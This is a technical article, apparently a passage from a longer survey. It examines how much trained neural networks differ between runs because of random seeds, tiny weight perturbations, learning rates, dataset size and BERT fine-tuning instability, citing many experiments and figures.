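Trying several seeds and keeping the best is worthwhile for the larger BERT model but nearly useless for the smaller one. For the smaller model, the seeds that scored in the top 15% on the validation data (a separate set used to choose between models) were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data.

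The larger model's instability may come partly from poor training settings. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) attributes such instability to problems with lowering the loss during training and with generalizing to new data. It proposes a simple remedy for both, which includes training for longer with a smaller learning rate and raising the rate gradually at the start.

### New kinds of data

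Jordan's other exception occurs when the test data are of a different kind from the training data. He tested his 1,000 ImageNet networks on several other collections of images. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.071 points on a collection designed to resemble the original test set. On a collection of sketches it was 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Jordan does not know why networks that are almost equally good at recognising photographs can differ more at recognising sketches.

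Language models can differ far more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the smaller BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the data order. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

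McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs that a model cannot judge correctly just by checking which words they share. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%.

A finite test set cannot explain a range that wide. The product pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is never more than one quarter, so independent errors on N sentences can give a standard deviation of at most 50/√N points, which is 5 points even with only 100 sentences. The ordinary training data did not determine whether a model should use word order in these cases, and different runs learned to treat it differently.

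These models also violate the calibration assumption on ordinary sentences. About 16% of answers were wrong, but two runs disagreed on only 6.9%. On 526 of the 9,815 examples, all 100 runs were wrong, which would almost never happen if the runs were calibrated. Some of those examples probably have incorrect labels, but the runs also share many real weaknesses that repeating the fine-tuning would not reveal.

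### Certified robustness

For images, certified robustness is the share of test images for which a verification program can prove that no change of up to a set amount in each pixel would alter the network's answer. Accuracy measures only how often the network is right on the images it receives. Two networks can give identical answers and still differ in certified robustness, because a much smaller change to the image may be enough to alter one network's answer.

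In 2026, researchers measured how much certified robustness varied between networks that differed only in their seeds, using ten seeds for each task. The standard deviation was up to 28.9 points for networks that read handwritten digits and up to 11.8 points for networks that look for frost in images of Mars. The largest improvement they found in recent papers on certified robustness was 9.85 points, and none of those papers reported how uncertain their results were.

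Independent errors could produce a standard deviation of 28.9 points only if the test set had three images or fewer, and 11.8 points only if it had 17 or fewer. The researchers repeated Jordan's comparison by measuring the same networks on a second test set. For handwritten digits, the correlation between scores on the two sets was between 0.966 and 0.989, depending on how large a change the proof had to cover. Seeds that scored above average on the first set were above average by almost as much on the second, whereas Jordan found the opposite for accuracy.

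The Mars results are less clear. The correlations ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, so a seed chosen for its robustness on one set might not be especially robust on another. With only ten seeds, a measured correlation of 0.311 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

### Image generators

Image generators can't be scored by counting right answers, so researchers usually use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 generators from different seeds and had each produce ten sets of 50,000 images. Scores for the same generator had a standard deviation of 0.137, while the generators' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.438, 3.2 times as large. When only the starting weights changed, the standard deviation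 was still 0.294. Generating more images would therefore not remove most of the spread.

Larger models and longer training did not remove the variation between seeds. The standard deviation stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the average score. The largest generator needed half as much training with the best seed as with the worst to reach the same score.

These differences in FID are real, but they may not matter to someone looking at the pictures, because FID can change with differences too small to see. The ranking of seeds also depends on how people use the generator. When Dufour and colleagues tuned a common setting that controls how closely each image follows its requested category, eight of the 25 seeds moved at least five places in the ranking.

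### Which measures the view covers

Jordan's argument is convincing for accuracy on data like the training data, if training is long and stable. It doesn't apply to certified robustness, to accuracy on some new kinds of data, or to runs that collapse. It also doesn't rule out high churn, which reached almost a third in Jiang and colleagues' experiment when only the starting weights changed.

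## The view that training magnifies any small difference, whatever its source

A third view is that training magnifies small differences so strongly that a rounding error or a change to one weight's last digit would have caused about as much churn as Jiang and colleagues measured. If so, the starting weights played no special role, and reusing one set of them will not make models agree unless everything else stays the same too.

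### Changing a single bit

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, then trained it again with the same seeds and deterministic arithmetic. They changed only one weight, in the first layer, by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The gap had narrowed to 0.12 points when training ended after 500 passes.

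They then trained 100 networks, changing a different weight by one bit each time, and repeated this for other tasks, with 20 networks for ImageNet. The table compares the churn among these networks with the churn when all the random parts of training varied.

| Task | Churn after one-bit changes | Churn with everything varied |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 14-layer network | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | 4.7% | 4.8% |
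| ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Small language model | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.30% | 0.56% |

On every task except handwritten digits, two runs from almost identical starting weights disagreed roughly as often as two runs from unrelated ones. Knowing the starting weights to nine decimal places would therefore barely help predict which images a trained network would get wrong.

Magnification also explains why different sources of randomness had such similar effects. For the 14-layer network, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 for the data order, 0.23 for data augmentation and 0.22 for the arithmetic. If these were separate contributions that added up, varying everything would give

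√(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) = 0.47

but the observed figure was 0.26. Summers and Dinneen argue that any source that alters the weights at all sets off the same instability, so further sources add little.

Some models do not magnify small differences. When Summers and Dinneen made one-bit changes to a linear model, which has no hidden layer, no test prediction changed. Adding just one fully connected hidden layer raised the standard deviation to 0.28 points. But a network with hidden units can also be stable. The two-unit network from the first section reaches 1 and −1 from starting weights of 0.2 and −0.3, and would do so from any nearby pair.

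Where training strongly magnifies small differences, averaging several models increases agreement between runs more than fixing one source of randomness does. Summers and Dinneen found that churn fell from 10.7% to 6.9% when each prediction came from an ensemble of two networks, and to 2.0% with ensembles of 20. They also reached 6.1% without extra training by repeatedly lowering the learning rate to zero during a single run, saving the network each time and averaging the five saved versions.

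### Short and long training

Jordan repeated the experiment with a slightly larger change, multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 before training. After 128 passes through CIFAR-10, the altered and unaltered networks classified 5.14% of test images differently, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

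Small differences take time to grow, though. In short runs, the altered weight led to a churn of 7.0% to 7.5%, while new seeds gave about 8.5%. Jordan also used separate seeds for the starting weights, data order and augmentation. With four passes through the data, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, and varying all three gave 0.45. With 64 passes, the standard deviations were 0.158 and 0.160, too close to tell apart even with 4,000 runs of each kind.

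### When training is most sensitive

A small change matters most near the start of training. Jordan found that the earlier he altered the weight, the more the finished networks disagreed. *The Butterfly Effect* (Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) compared runs that were identical apart from a small disturbance. Even extremely small disturbances reliably made the runs diverge during an early "chaotic" phase, but this sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on.

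One of their measures is the loss barrier. Suppose two trained networks have weights A and B. Moving from A to B in a straight line passes through a series of blended networks, and the barrier is the most that their loss rises above a straight line between the losses at the two ends:

barrier = max over t of [ L((1 − t)A + tB) − (1 − t)L(A) − tL(B) ]

where L is the loss and t runs from 0 to 1. A high barrier means that the two networks lie in separate valleys of the loss.

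Two networks can produce the same outputs and still have a high barrier between them. In the two-unit network, the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give a perfect model and differ only in which unit handles positive inputs. Halfway between them, both weights are zero, so the output is always zero, the loss is 1 and the barrier is 1. Swapping the units of one network makes the weights identical and removes the barrier. For this reason, Altıntaş and colleagues also measured barriers after reordering the units of one network to match the other.

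Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let one source of randomness vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when that source varied from the start, and the spread shrank only gradually as they delayed the variation further. This seems to conflict with the rapid fall in sensitivity, but their runs kept receiving new differences until training ended. A network that no longer magnifies one small disturbance may still end up different after thousands of them.

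### Riddled basins

Magnification alone does not explain why a smaller change should have as large an effect as a bigger one. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) proposes an answer based on the shape of the basins of attraction. The paper has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as *L'Intelligenza artificiale è imprevedibile per una ragione matematica* (Pace, 2026) reported in November.

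Let f(ε) be the probability that two starting points no more than ε apart in any weight lead to different outcomes. For small ε, it typically follows a power law:

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

The uncertainty exponent, φ, measures how much predictability improves when the starting weights are known more precisely, because halving f(ε) requires reducing ε by a factor of 2^(1/φ).

In the two-unit network, success depends only on whether the starting weights have different signs, so the boundary between success and failure is simple. If the weights are drawn from the range −0.5 to 0.5, moving each by a random amount of up to 0.01 changes the outcome for about 1% of draws, and moving each by up to 0.001 changes it for about 0.1%. The exponent is 1, so the share of draws with an uncertain outcome falls tenfold when the weights are specified ten times more precisely.

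Fractal boundaries, with detail at every scale, have lower exponents. An ordinary fractal boundary, the kind Ly and Gong think earlier studies found, has zero volume. Almost every starting point therefore has a neighbourhood, perhaps a very small one, in which all points lead to the same outcome, so the outcome is predictable if the starting point is known precisely enough.

A basin is riddled if every region around each of its points, however small, contains a nonzero volume of starting points that lead somewhere else. Knowing the starting point more precisely then never guarantees a correct prediction.

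### How a basin becomes riddled

Ly and Gong demonstrate riddling in a network with two hidden units. Each unit has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, and the network is

output = ½b₁ tanh(√2 a₁x) + ½b₂ tanh(√2 a₂x)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The training data are eight examples with random inputs and random answers. Each step of gradient descent uses all eight, so nothing is random once training begins.

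The networks whose two units have equal weights form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights. Equal units stay equal, so a run that starts in this plane never leaves it. A second plane contains the networks in which one unit's weights are the negatives of the other's. Most runs that start outside the planes approach one of them. At high learning rates, the weights in some runs instead grow without limit.

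At a learning rate of 2.7, runs in the first plane move chaotically and never settle, and a small difference between two of them grows by about 13% per step on average. A run just outside the plane gets about 2% closer to it per step on average, which is why the plane attracts runs.

But this attraction sometimes reverses. Ly and Gong divided a long run into stretches of 32 steps and found that a small distance from the plane would have grown in 28.9% of them. With stretches of 512 steps, it would have grown in 0.7%. Certain points in the plane therefore repel nearby runs, which may end up in the other plane or diverge. Because the motion is chaotic, runs from all over the basin pass close to these points, so the starting points that end up elsewhere are scattered through the whole basin, at every scale.

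Ly and Gong mapped the outcomes for a grid of 2,047 by 2,047 starting points. When they magnified areas that had looked uniform, they found other outcomes mixed in. The uncertainty exponent was 0.080, which means that halving the chance of a wrong prediction would require knowing the starting weights about 5,800 times more precisely.

The result depends on the high learning rate. At 0.1, the same network showed no riddling, and at 1 it showed a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions. The result also shows little about how good the trained networks are. Reversing the signs of both weights of a tanh unit leaves its contribution unchanged, so every network in one plane has a counterpart in the other that computes the same function. Which plane a run ends in therefore need not matter to a user, although it does matter if the run diverges.

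### Half a million networks

To look for similar behaviour in deeper networks, Ly and Gong trained about 500,000 of them, including image classifiers and the language model BERT. Their main example is a 12-layer network that reads handwritten digits and has 12,036 weights. They gave half the training examples wrong labels, partly to speed up the experiments. They also fixed the batch order and ran one set of experiments on ordinary processors to make the arithmetic deterministic.

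During training, some units in the last hidden layer vanished, meaning they lost nearly all their weight. Ly and Gong classified outcomes by which units vanished and found 1,772 different outcomes on a grid of 255 by 255 starting points. They then compared pairs of starting points near one position on the grid. Reducing the distance between the points in a pair by ten orders of magnitude did not make matching outcomes more likely, and the exponent relating distance to the chance of a mismatch was 0.000 ± 0.002. When the starting points were one bit apart, 47.7% of pairs still ended with different sets of vanished units.

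The networks' predictions differed much less than their weights. Churn was about 2.9%, and it too stayed the same however close the starting points were. Nearly all of these differences were between good models. Accuracy on the grid averaged 97.6%, with a reported variation of 0.5 points, excluding runs in which all the weights shrank towards zero, which did no better than guessing.

With correct labels, churn averaged 3.5%, except when the starting points differed so little that rounding removed the difference. When BERT was fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, churn averaged 27%. Churn cannot exceed the sum of two models' error rates, so these models must have misclassified at least 13.5% of reviews on average. Across the highly sensitive set-ups, churn rose in proportion to test error, which fits the link between error and disagreement in calibrated runs.

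These measurements do not prove that the basins of deep networks are riddled, and Ly and Gong call riddling only a "candidate" explanation. An ordinary fractal boundary with an exponent very close to zero would look the same at every scale a computer can represent. The distinction matters little in practice, because storing the starting weights more precisely would not make the result of training predictable in either case.

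### Learning rate and reproducibility

In most of Ly and Gong's set-ups, tiny differences had large effects at the learning rate that trained the network best. Lower rates made the results more reproducible but worsened training performance. For BERT, cutting the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0000001 reduced churn from 27% to 0.1%. The digit classifier trained on correct labels was an exception, because a lower learning rate reduced its churn from 3.5% to about 0.4% without the same trade-off.

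Part of this trade-off may reflect too little training. With a learning rate 500 times lower and the same number of steps, the weights hardly move, so two networks that start almost identical will end almost identical, whether or not they have learned anything useful.

Jordan found no such trade-off when he measured accuracy instead of churn. He trained 1,000 networks at each of 13 learning rates, and the rate with the highest average accuracy, 0.5, also had the smallest spread in accuracy. Doubling the rate to 1.0 raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but he estimated that the variance in true accuracy rose fivefold. He suggests that the best learning rate is the highest one that does not make some networks truly better than others. His results are compatible with the churn finding because networks can disagree on many images and still be equally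 accurate.

Low learning rates protect against tiny changes in the starting weights, but they can preserve the effects of large ones. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* tested this by training a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 from starting weights at 25 different scales, with ten seeds per scale. With plain small-batch gradient descent and a learning rate that started at 0.001, average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. All these networks had learned at least 99.5% of their training examples, and extending training from 300 passes to 5,000 barely changed the gap.

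The gap disappeared under a standard training recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, data augmentation, momentum (which carries over part of each step into the next) and weight decay. Test accuracy was then 94.2%, and differences in scale changed it by 0.0 points. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and a network with only two weights shows why this helps. Suppose the output is abx and the loss is (abx − y)². If the steps are very small, the weights change at the rates

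da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga, where g = 2x(abx − y)

so a² − b² changes at the rate −2gab + 2gab = 0. Any imbalance between the two starting weights therefore lasts for the whole of training. Weight decay of strength λ adds −λa to the first rate and −λb to the second, and the imbalance then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). Here t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which explains why more passes at a very low learning rate achieve so little.

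The larger networks behaved similarly. The gap in accuracy between scales was still 17.4 points when λt reached about 0.94, but was below one point at 4.7. In the two-weight network, these values of λt would leave 15% and less than 0.01% of the original imbalance.

The experiment varied the initialisation scheme and averaged over seeds, so it does not measure the effect of a single draw. But it shows that training can remove the effect of the starting weights' overall scale. The standard recipe that removed it resembles the ones Summers and Dinneen, and separately Jordan, used when they found that altering one weight changed many predictions. So a network's individual predictions can depend on the last digits of its starting weights even when its accuracy is insensitive to their scale.

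### Image generators that resist small changes

The clearest evidence against this view comes from image generators. Dufour and colleagues trained the same generator 24 times with the starting weights, data order and training noise all fixed, so the runs could differ only because of hardware rounding. The final weights differed by about 5% to 6% of their overall size, and in one run by 33%. Yet the standard deviation of the FID score was only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when the seeds changed too. It was also smaller than the variation of 0.119 from generating new sets of images with a single model.

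If every small difference led to the full spread, rounding errors should have produced it too. They apparently did in Pham and colleagues' larger classifiers, since accuracy varied about as much with fixed seeds as with random ones. The generators' rounding errors also occurred throughout training, so they had more chances to take effect than a single one-bit change.

The generators may have stayed in roughly the same region of weight space. Two unrelated sets of weights of the same size would typically differ by about 141% of that size, far more than 5% or 6%. The comparison also used a running average of the weights over training, which could have smoothed out some of the differences. The control runs may also have been too short. They lasted 400,000 steps, while other generators in the study trained for up to 2 million, and Jordan's classifiers showed the full effect of a small change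 only after long training. No experiment has separated these explanations.

FID might also miss differences between individual images. Two generators could turn the same random input into different pictures and still get the same score. But this can't be the whole explanation, because new seeds did change the score.

### How much the starting weights add

Tiny changes to one set of starting weights provide a baseline for measuring how much the choice of starting weights matters. The variance between runs from different starting weights has two parts:

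variance with new starting weights = average variance around one starting point + variance between the averages of different starting points

Only the second part reflects starting points that are better or worse on average. The table shows its estimated share, found by subtracting the variance after tiny changes from the variance with new starting weights. The tiny changes are one-bit changes for the classifiers, which are from Summers and Dinneen, and hardware noise for the generator, which is from Dufour and colleagues.

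| Model | Spread with new starting weights | Spread after tiny changes | Share due to the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-6 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, ShuffleNetv2 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 36% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.047 | 0.035 | 45% |
| Image generator (FID) | 0.294 | 0.047 | 97% |

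The shares for individual classifiers are rough, because each standard deviation is uncertain by 5% to 10%. But the spread after one-bit changes was smaller in all six, which suggests that the starting point has some effect on test accuracy. For the five CIFAR-10 networks, it accounts for about a quarter of the variance on average. The total spread is small, so for the 14-layer network the starting point's share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 points.

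For the generator, almost all the variation between starting points remains after the subtraction. So some starting weights did lead to better FID scores than others, at least with the data order and training noise that Dufour and colleagues used. But the baseline comes from a single starting point, and others could be more sensitive to rounding. A firmer estimate would need many slightly altered runs from each of several starting points.

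Tang and colleagues' experiment with number sequences also suggests that magnification has limits. Sharing starting weights helped a preference pass between models, which would not have happened if differences in data order had erased every trace of the common start.

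## Why small datasets increase the dependence, and when they do not

Training leaves parts of the starting weights unchanged when the data never affect them, and with fewer examples, more of the starting weights stay unchanged. For the simplest kind of model, we can calculate exactly how much these unchanged parts alter the predictions.

### Linear regression with too few examples

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has two weights and one training example, with inputs (1, 1) and the answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, so the problem is underdetermined. Both inputs are 1, so both weights always get the same gradient, and the difference between them never changes. Gradient descent ends at (1, 1) if the weights start at (0, 0), and at (1.4, 0.6) if they start at (0.5, −0.3). For a new input of (1, −1), the first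 model predicts 0 and the second predicts 0.8.

The same thing happens with d weights and n independent examples, as long as n is less than d. The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the error on that example, so every step moves the weights along some combination of the n inputs. The other d − n directions never receive any gradient. If the learning rate is small enough for training to settle, it ends at

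final weights = minimum-norm fit + the part of w₀ in the untouched directions

Here w₀ stands for the starting weights, and the minimum-norm fit is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That fit is the same in every run, so all the variation comes from w₀. Suppose each starting weight is an independent draw with mean zero and variance s². The variance of a prediction is then s² times the squared length of the part of the new input that lies in the untouched directions. For an input of length 1 pointing in a random direction, that part is (d − n)/d on average, so

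variance of a prediction across runs = s² × (d − n)/d

With 100 weights, the results are:

| Training examples | Variance across runs | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 s² | 0.89 s |
| 90 | 0.10 s² | 0.32 s |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A known linear relation among the weights could remove an untouched direction just as an example does.

Runs that agree can still make wrong predictions. Starting every run from zero removes the spread even with 20 examples, but those examples still give no information about the other 80 directions. Adding examples can also make the runs agree more closely while their predictions get worse. If the training answers contain random errors with variance σ² and the inputs follow a bell curve, those errors add σ² × n/(d − n − 1) to the expected squared error of a prediction. This is 0.25σ² with 20 examples and 10σ² with 90. With 100 examples, the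 expected squared error is infinite. Every run trained on the same data shares these mistakes, so comparing runs cannot reveal them. They shrink again once there are many more examples than weights.

### What changes in deep networks

In linear regression, the directions in which training doesn't change the weights stay the same throughout. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the current weights, so these directions shift as the weights change. A part of the starting weights that the first step doesn't change may change at the hundredth step, and no simple formula gives how much of the starting weights remains after training.

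Deep networks also have separate basins of attraction, and more data does not necessarily merge them. The two-unit networks that failed still failed with more data, and most of Springer and Kenyon's smallest networks failed even with a constant supply of new Game of Life boards.

The failed networks do not fit even the training data, whereas the linear regression runs all fit it perfectly and disagree only on other inputs.

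### Equal on one test, different on another

Training on a large dataset can leave the weights unchanged in as many directions as training on a small one. If the linear model with 100 weights has a million training examples whose inputs all lie in the same 20 directions, all runs will agree perfectly on new inputs of the same kind. But their predictions on inputs pointing in random directions will have a variance of 0.80 s², the same as with 20 examples.

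D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models may behave differently from one another under new conditions.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the average number of days, D, that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with 4.5%.

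When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value they gave to D, the length of time patients stay infectious. Case counts from later in the epidemic or medical evidence about D would have removed this dependence, but more precise counts of early cases would not have.

They found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images. They tested both groups on distorted copies of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy and run-to-run spread, both in percentage points.

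| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.11 | 86.2 ± 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

On 50,000 images, independent errors could produce a spread of at most 0.22 points. The spread on pixelated images was larger than that, so some ResNet-50 networks really were better than others at recognising them. Their scores on ordinary images did not show which ones. The extra 300 million images improved accuracy on every test but did not always reduce the spread. On images with changed contrast, the spread was larger with the extra images, perhaps partly because ResNet-50 did so badly there that its networks had little room to differ.

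The seeds in this experiment may have changed more than the starting weights. In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues isolate the effect of randomly drawn weights mathematically, using a very wide network whose first layer stays at its random values. Any two draws of that layer give equally accurate models, but the researchers could choose a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled one model's error and hardly affected the other's.

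### The dispute over fine-tuning BERT

Early users of BERT noticed that fine-tuning it (training the finished model further on a new task) often went wrong on small datasets. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured this with 2,100 runs on four tasks. Of the model's 340 million weights, only the 2,048 in a new final layer started out random, and the rest came from pretraining. One seed set the random weights and another set the data order. Dodge and colleagues ran every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on each of the three smaller tasks, and every combination of 15 of each kind on the largest.

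| Task | Training examples | Total spread | Spread with starting weights fixed | Spread with data order fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST: is a film review positive? | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

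RTE and SST are both scored by accuracy, and the spread on RTE was 25 times as large as on SST. The linear formula does not account for this difference, because with 340 million weights, (d − n)/d is above 0.999 for both tasks. The difference arose partly because some runs on the three smaller tasks failed and did no better than always giving the most common answer.

Fixing the starting weights of the final layer removed at most about a tenth of the variance across these runs on RTE and MRPC, and about a fifth on CoLA, which was too little to make them reliable. Fixing the data order removed no more, so the outcome seems to have depended mostly on the combination of starting weights and data order.

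Dodge and colleagues also argue that some draws are better than others, because the best and worst seeds had significantly different averages. That test is too lenient. Even if 25 seeds were equally good, the best and worst would typically differ with a p-value of about 0.008 just because they are the extremes. The p-value for starting weights on CoLA was 0.007, about what chance would produce. The values for RTE (0.00028) and MRPC (0.000002) are stronger evidence. One draw of the final layer also came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. If the rankings were random, some seed would do this well about once in 2,600 times, but that figure overstates the evidence because Dodge and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the results.

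In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow tested whether the small number of examples caused the failures. They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, which is only about 190 steps, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. They then trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, which for the largest dataset meant about 314 passes through the 1,000 examples. The spread across seeds returned almost to its original level, and only one run failed across all three tasks.

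The failed runs that Mosbach and colleagues examined had hardly reduced their training loss, and the gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished. The runs therefore failed because training did not find any solution that fit the data, not because the data allowed too many.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced many of these failures to a change in Adam, the optimiser that most people used with BERT. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and standard Adam corrects for this. The version released with BERT left the correction out, which made step t too long by a factor of

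(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

This factor is 3.2 at the first step, 6.5 at the tenth, 3.2 at the hundredth and 1.3 at the thousandth. On a small dataset, training ends while the steps are still much too long. Without the correction, 24 of 50 runs on RTE scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. Restoring the correction greatly reduced the spread on all four tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested.

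They also compared full and reduced versions of the same datasets, using the corrected optimiser and 20 seeds. The table gives average scores and spreads for three tasks, including STS-B, in which the model rates how similar two sentences are.

| Task | Full dataset, three passes | 1,000 examples, three passes | 1,000 examples, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (3,668 examples) | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 80.5 ± 3.3 | 83.8 ± 2.1 |
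| STS-B (5,749 examples) | 89.0 ± 0.6 | 84.7 ± 1.4 | 88.0 ± 0.4 |
| CoLA (8,551 examples) | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 45.9 ± 1.6 | 48.8 ± 1.4 |

With three passes through the training data, cutting the dataset more than doubled the spread in scores on MRPC and STS-B and left it about the same on CoLA. Longer training removed the increase on STS-B and some of it on MRPC, but it did not make up for the missing examples. On CoLA, the reduced dataset gave no more spread than the full one, though the average score was 14 points lower.

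Zhang and colleagues also found that more randomness in the starting weights can make runs more alike. They replaced the pretrained weights in BERT's top layers with new random ones before fine-tuning. On 1,000 examples from MNLI, another task about whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 66.4% and the spread fell from 4.2 points to 0.6. The pretrained top layers had apparently been a poor starting point. Keeping all the pretrained weights and training for longer gave a similar improvement, with an average of 67.5% and a spread of 1.1 points.

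A small spread can also be a sign that training failed. In Mosbach and colleagues' runs on RTE, the original recipe had a spread of 4.5 points, and a method meant to stabilise training had a spread of 7.9. But the original recipe averaged only 50.9%, below the 53% that always giving the more common answer would score, while the other method averaged 65.3%. Their own recipe, with the corrected optimiser and 20 passes, had a spread of 2.7 and an average of 67.3%.

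These experiments are strong evidence that too few steps and a faulty optimiser caused most of the failed runs. Mosbach and colleagues go further and call the size of the dataset "orthogonal" to stability, but their evidence supports this only for the spread in scores. They did not measure churn, which probably rose, because models trained on less data make more errors and so their predictions can differ on more examples. Churn was 30.7% for Jiang and colleagues' networks, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and about 5% for Jordan's, trained on all 50,000. The networks and training methods also differed, so the amount of data explains only part of that gap.

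### Does spread rise as tasks shrink?

Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two language models with ten seeds on 12 tasks. They trained all the weights of RoBERTa-large, which is similar in size to the larger BERT model. Llama3.2-3B is about nine times as large, but they trained only about 2.3 million weights added to it. The table shows the spread in accuracy. It leaves out CoLA, which uses a different score, and includes two versions of RTE, one from each of the GLUE and SuperGLUE task collections.

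| Task | Training examples | RoBERTa spread | Llama spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 250 | 3.95 | 2.03 |
| COPA | 400 | 16.83 | 5.17 |
| RTE (GLUE) | 2,490 | 1.48 | 3.34 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 2,500 | 16.67 | 2.77 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| WiC | 5,428 | 2.77 | 1.58 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 7.35 | 1.62 |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 13.30 | 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
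| QQP | 363,846 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Tasks with smaller datasets tended to have more spread, but Bui and colleagues report a correlation of only −0.39 for RoBERTa. With 11 tasks, this is compatible with no relationship. Correlating the tasks' ranks instead of the raw numbers gives −0.64 for RoBERTa and −0.88 for Llama.

The exceptions for RoBERTa look like failed runs. The two versions of RTE have almost the same number of examples, but one had 11 times the spread of the other. An earlier version of the study, by Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), found a similar gap with five seeds. It used a learning rate of 0.00001 for the stable version of RTE and 0.00002 for the unstable one. There may be other differences, but dataset size cannot explain the gap.

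A failed run can easily go unseen when only a few seeds are tested. On BoolQ, the spread was 0.24 points with five seeds and 7.35 with ten. The ten-seed average and spread are consistent with nine runs near 85.5% and one near 61%.

### Small test sets

The pattern in the table could also come from small test sets, because tasks with few training examples usually have few test examples too. QQP has 146 times as many training examples and 146 times as many test examples as the GLUE version of RTE. On yes-or-no questions, two runs disagree only when one is right and the other wrong, so independent errors on N test questions would cause a spread of √(churn/2N). For RoBERTa, this formula gives 1.3 points on RTE and 0.07 on QQP, while the observed spreads were 1.48 and 0.06. Chance differences in test scores could therefore explain nearly all the difference in spread between these two tasks.

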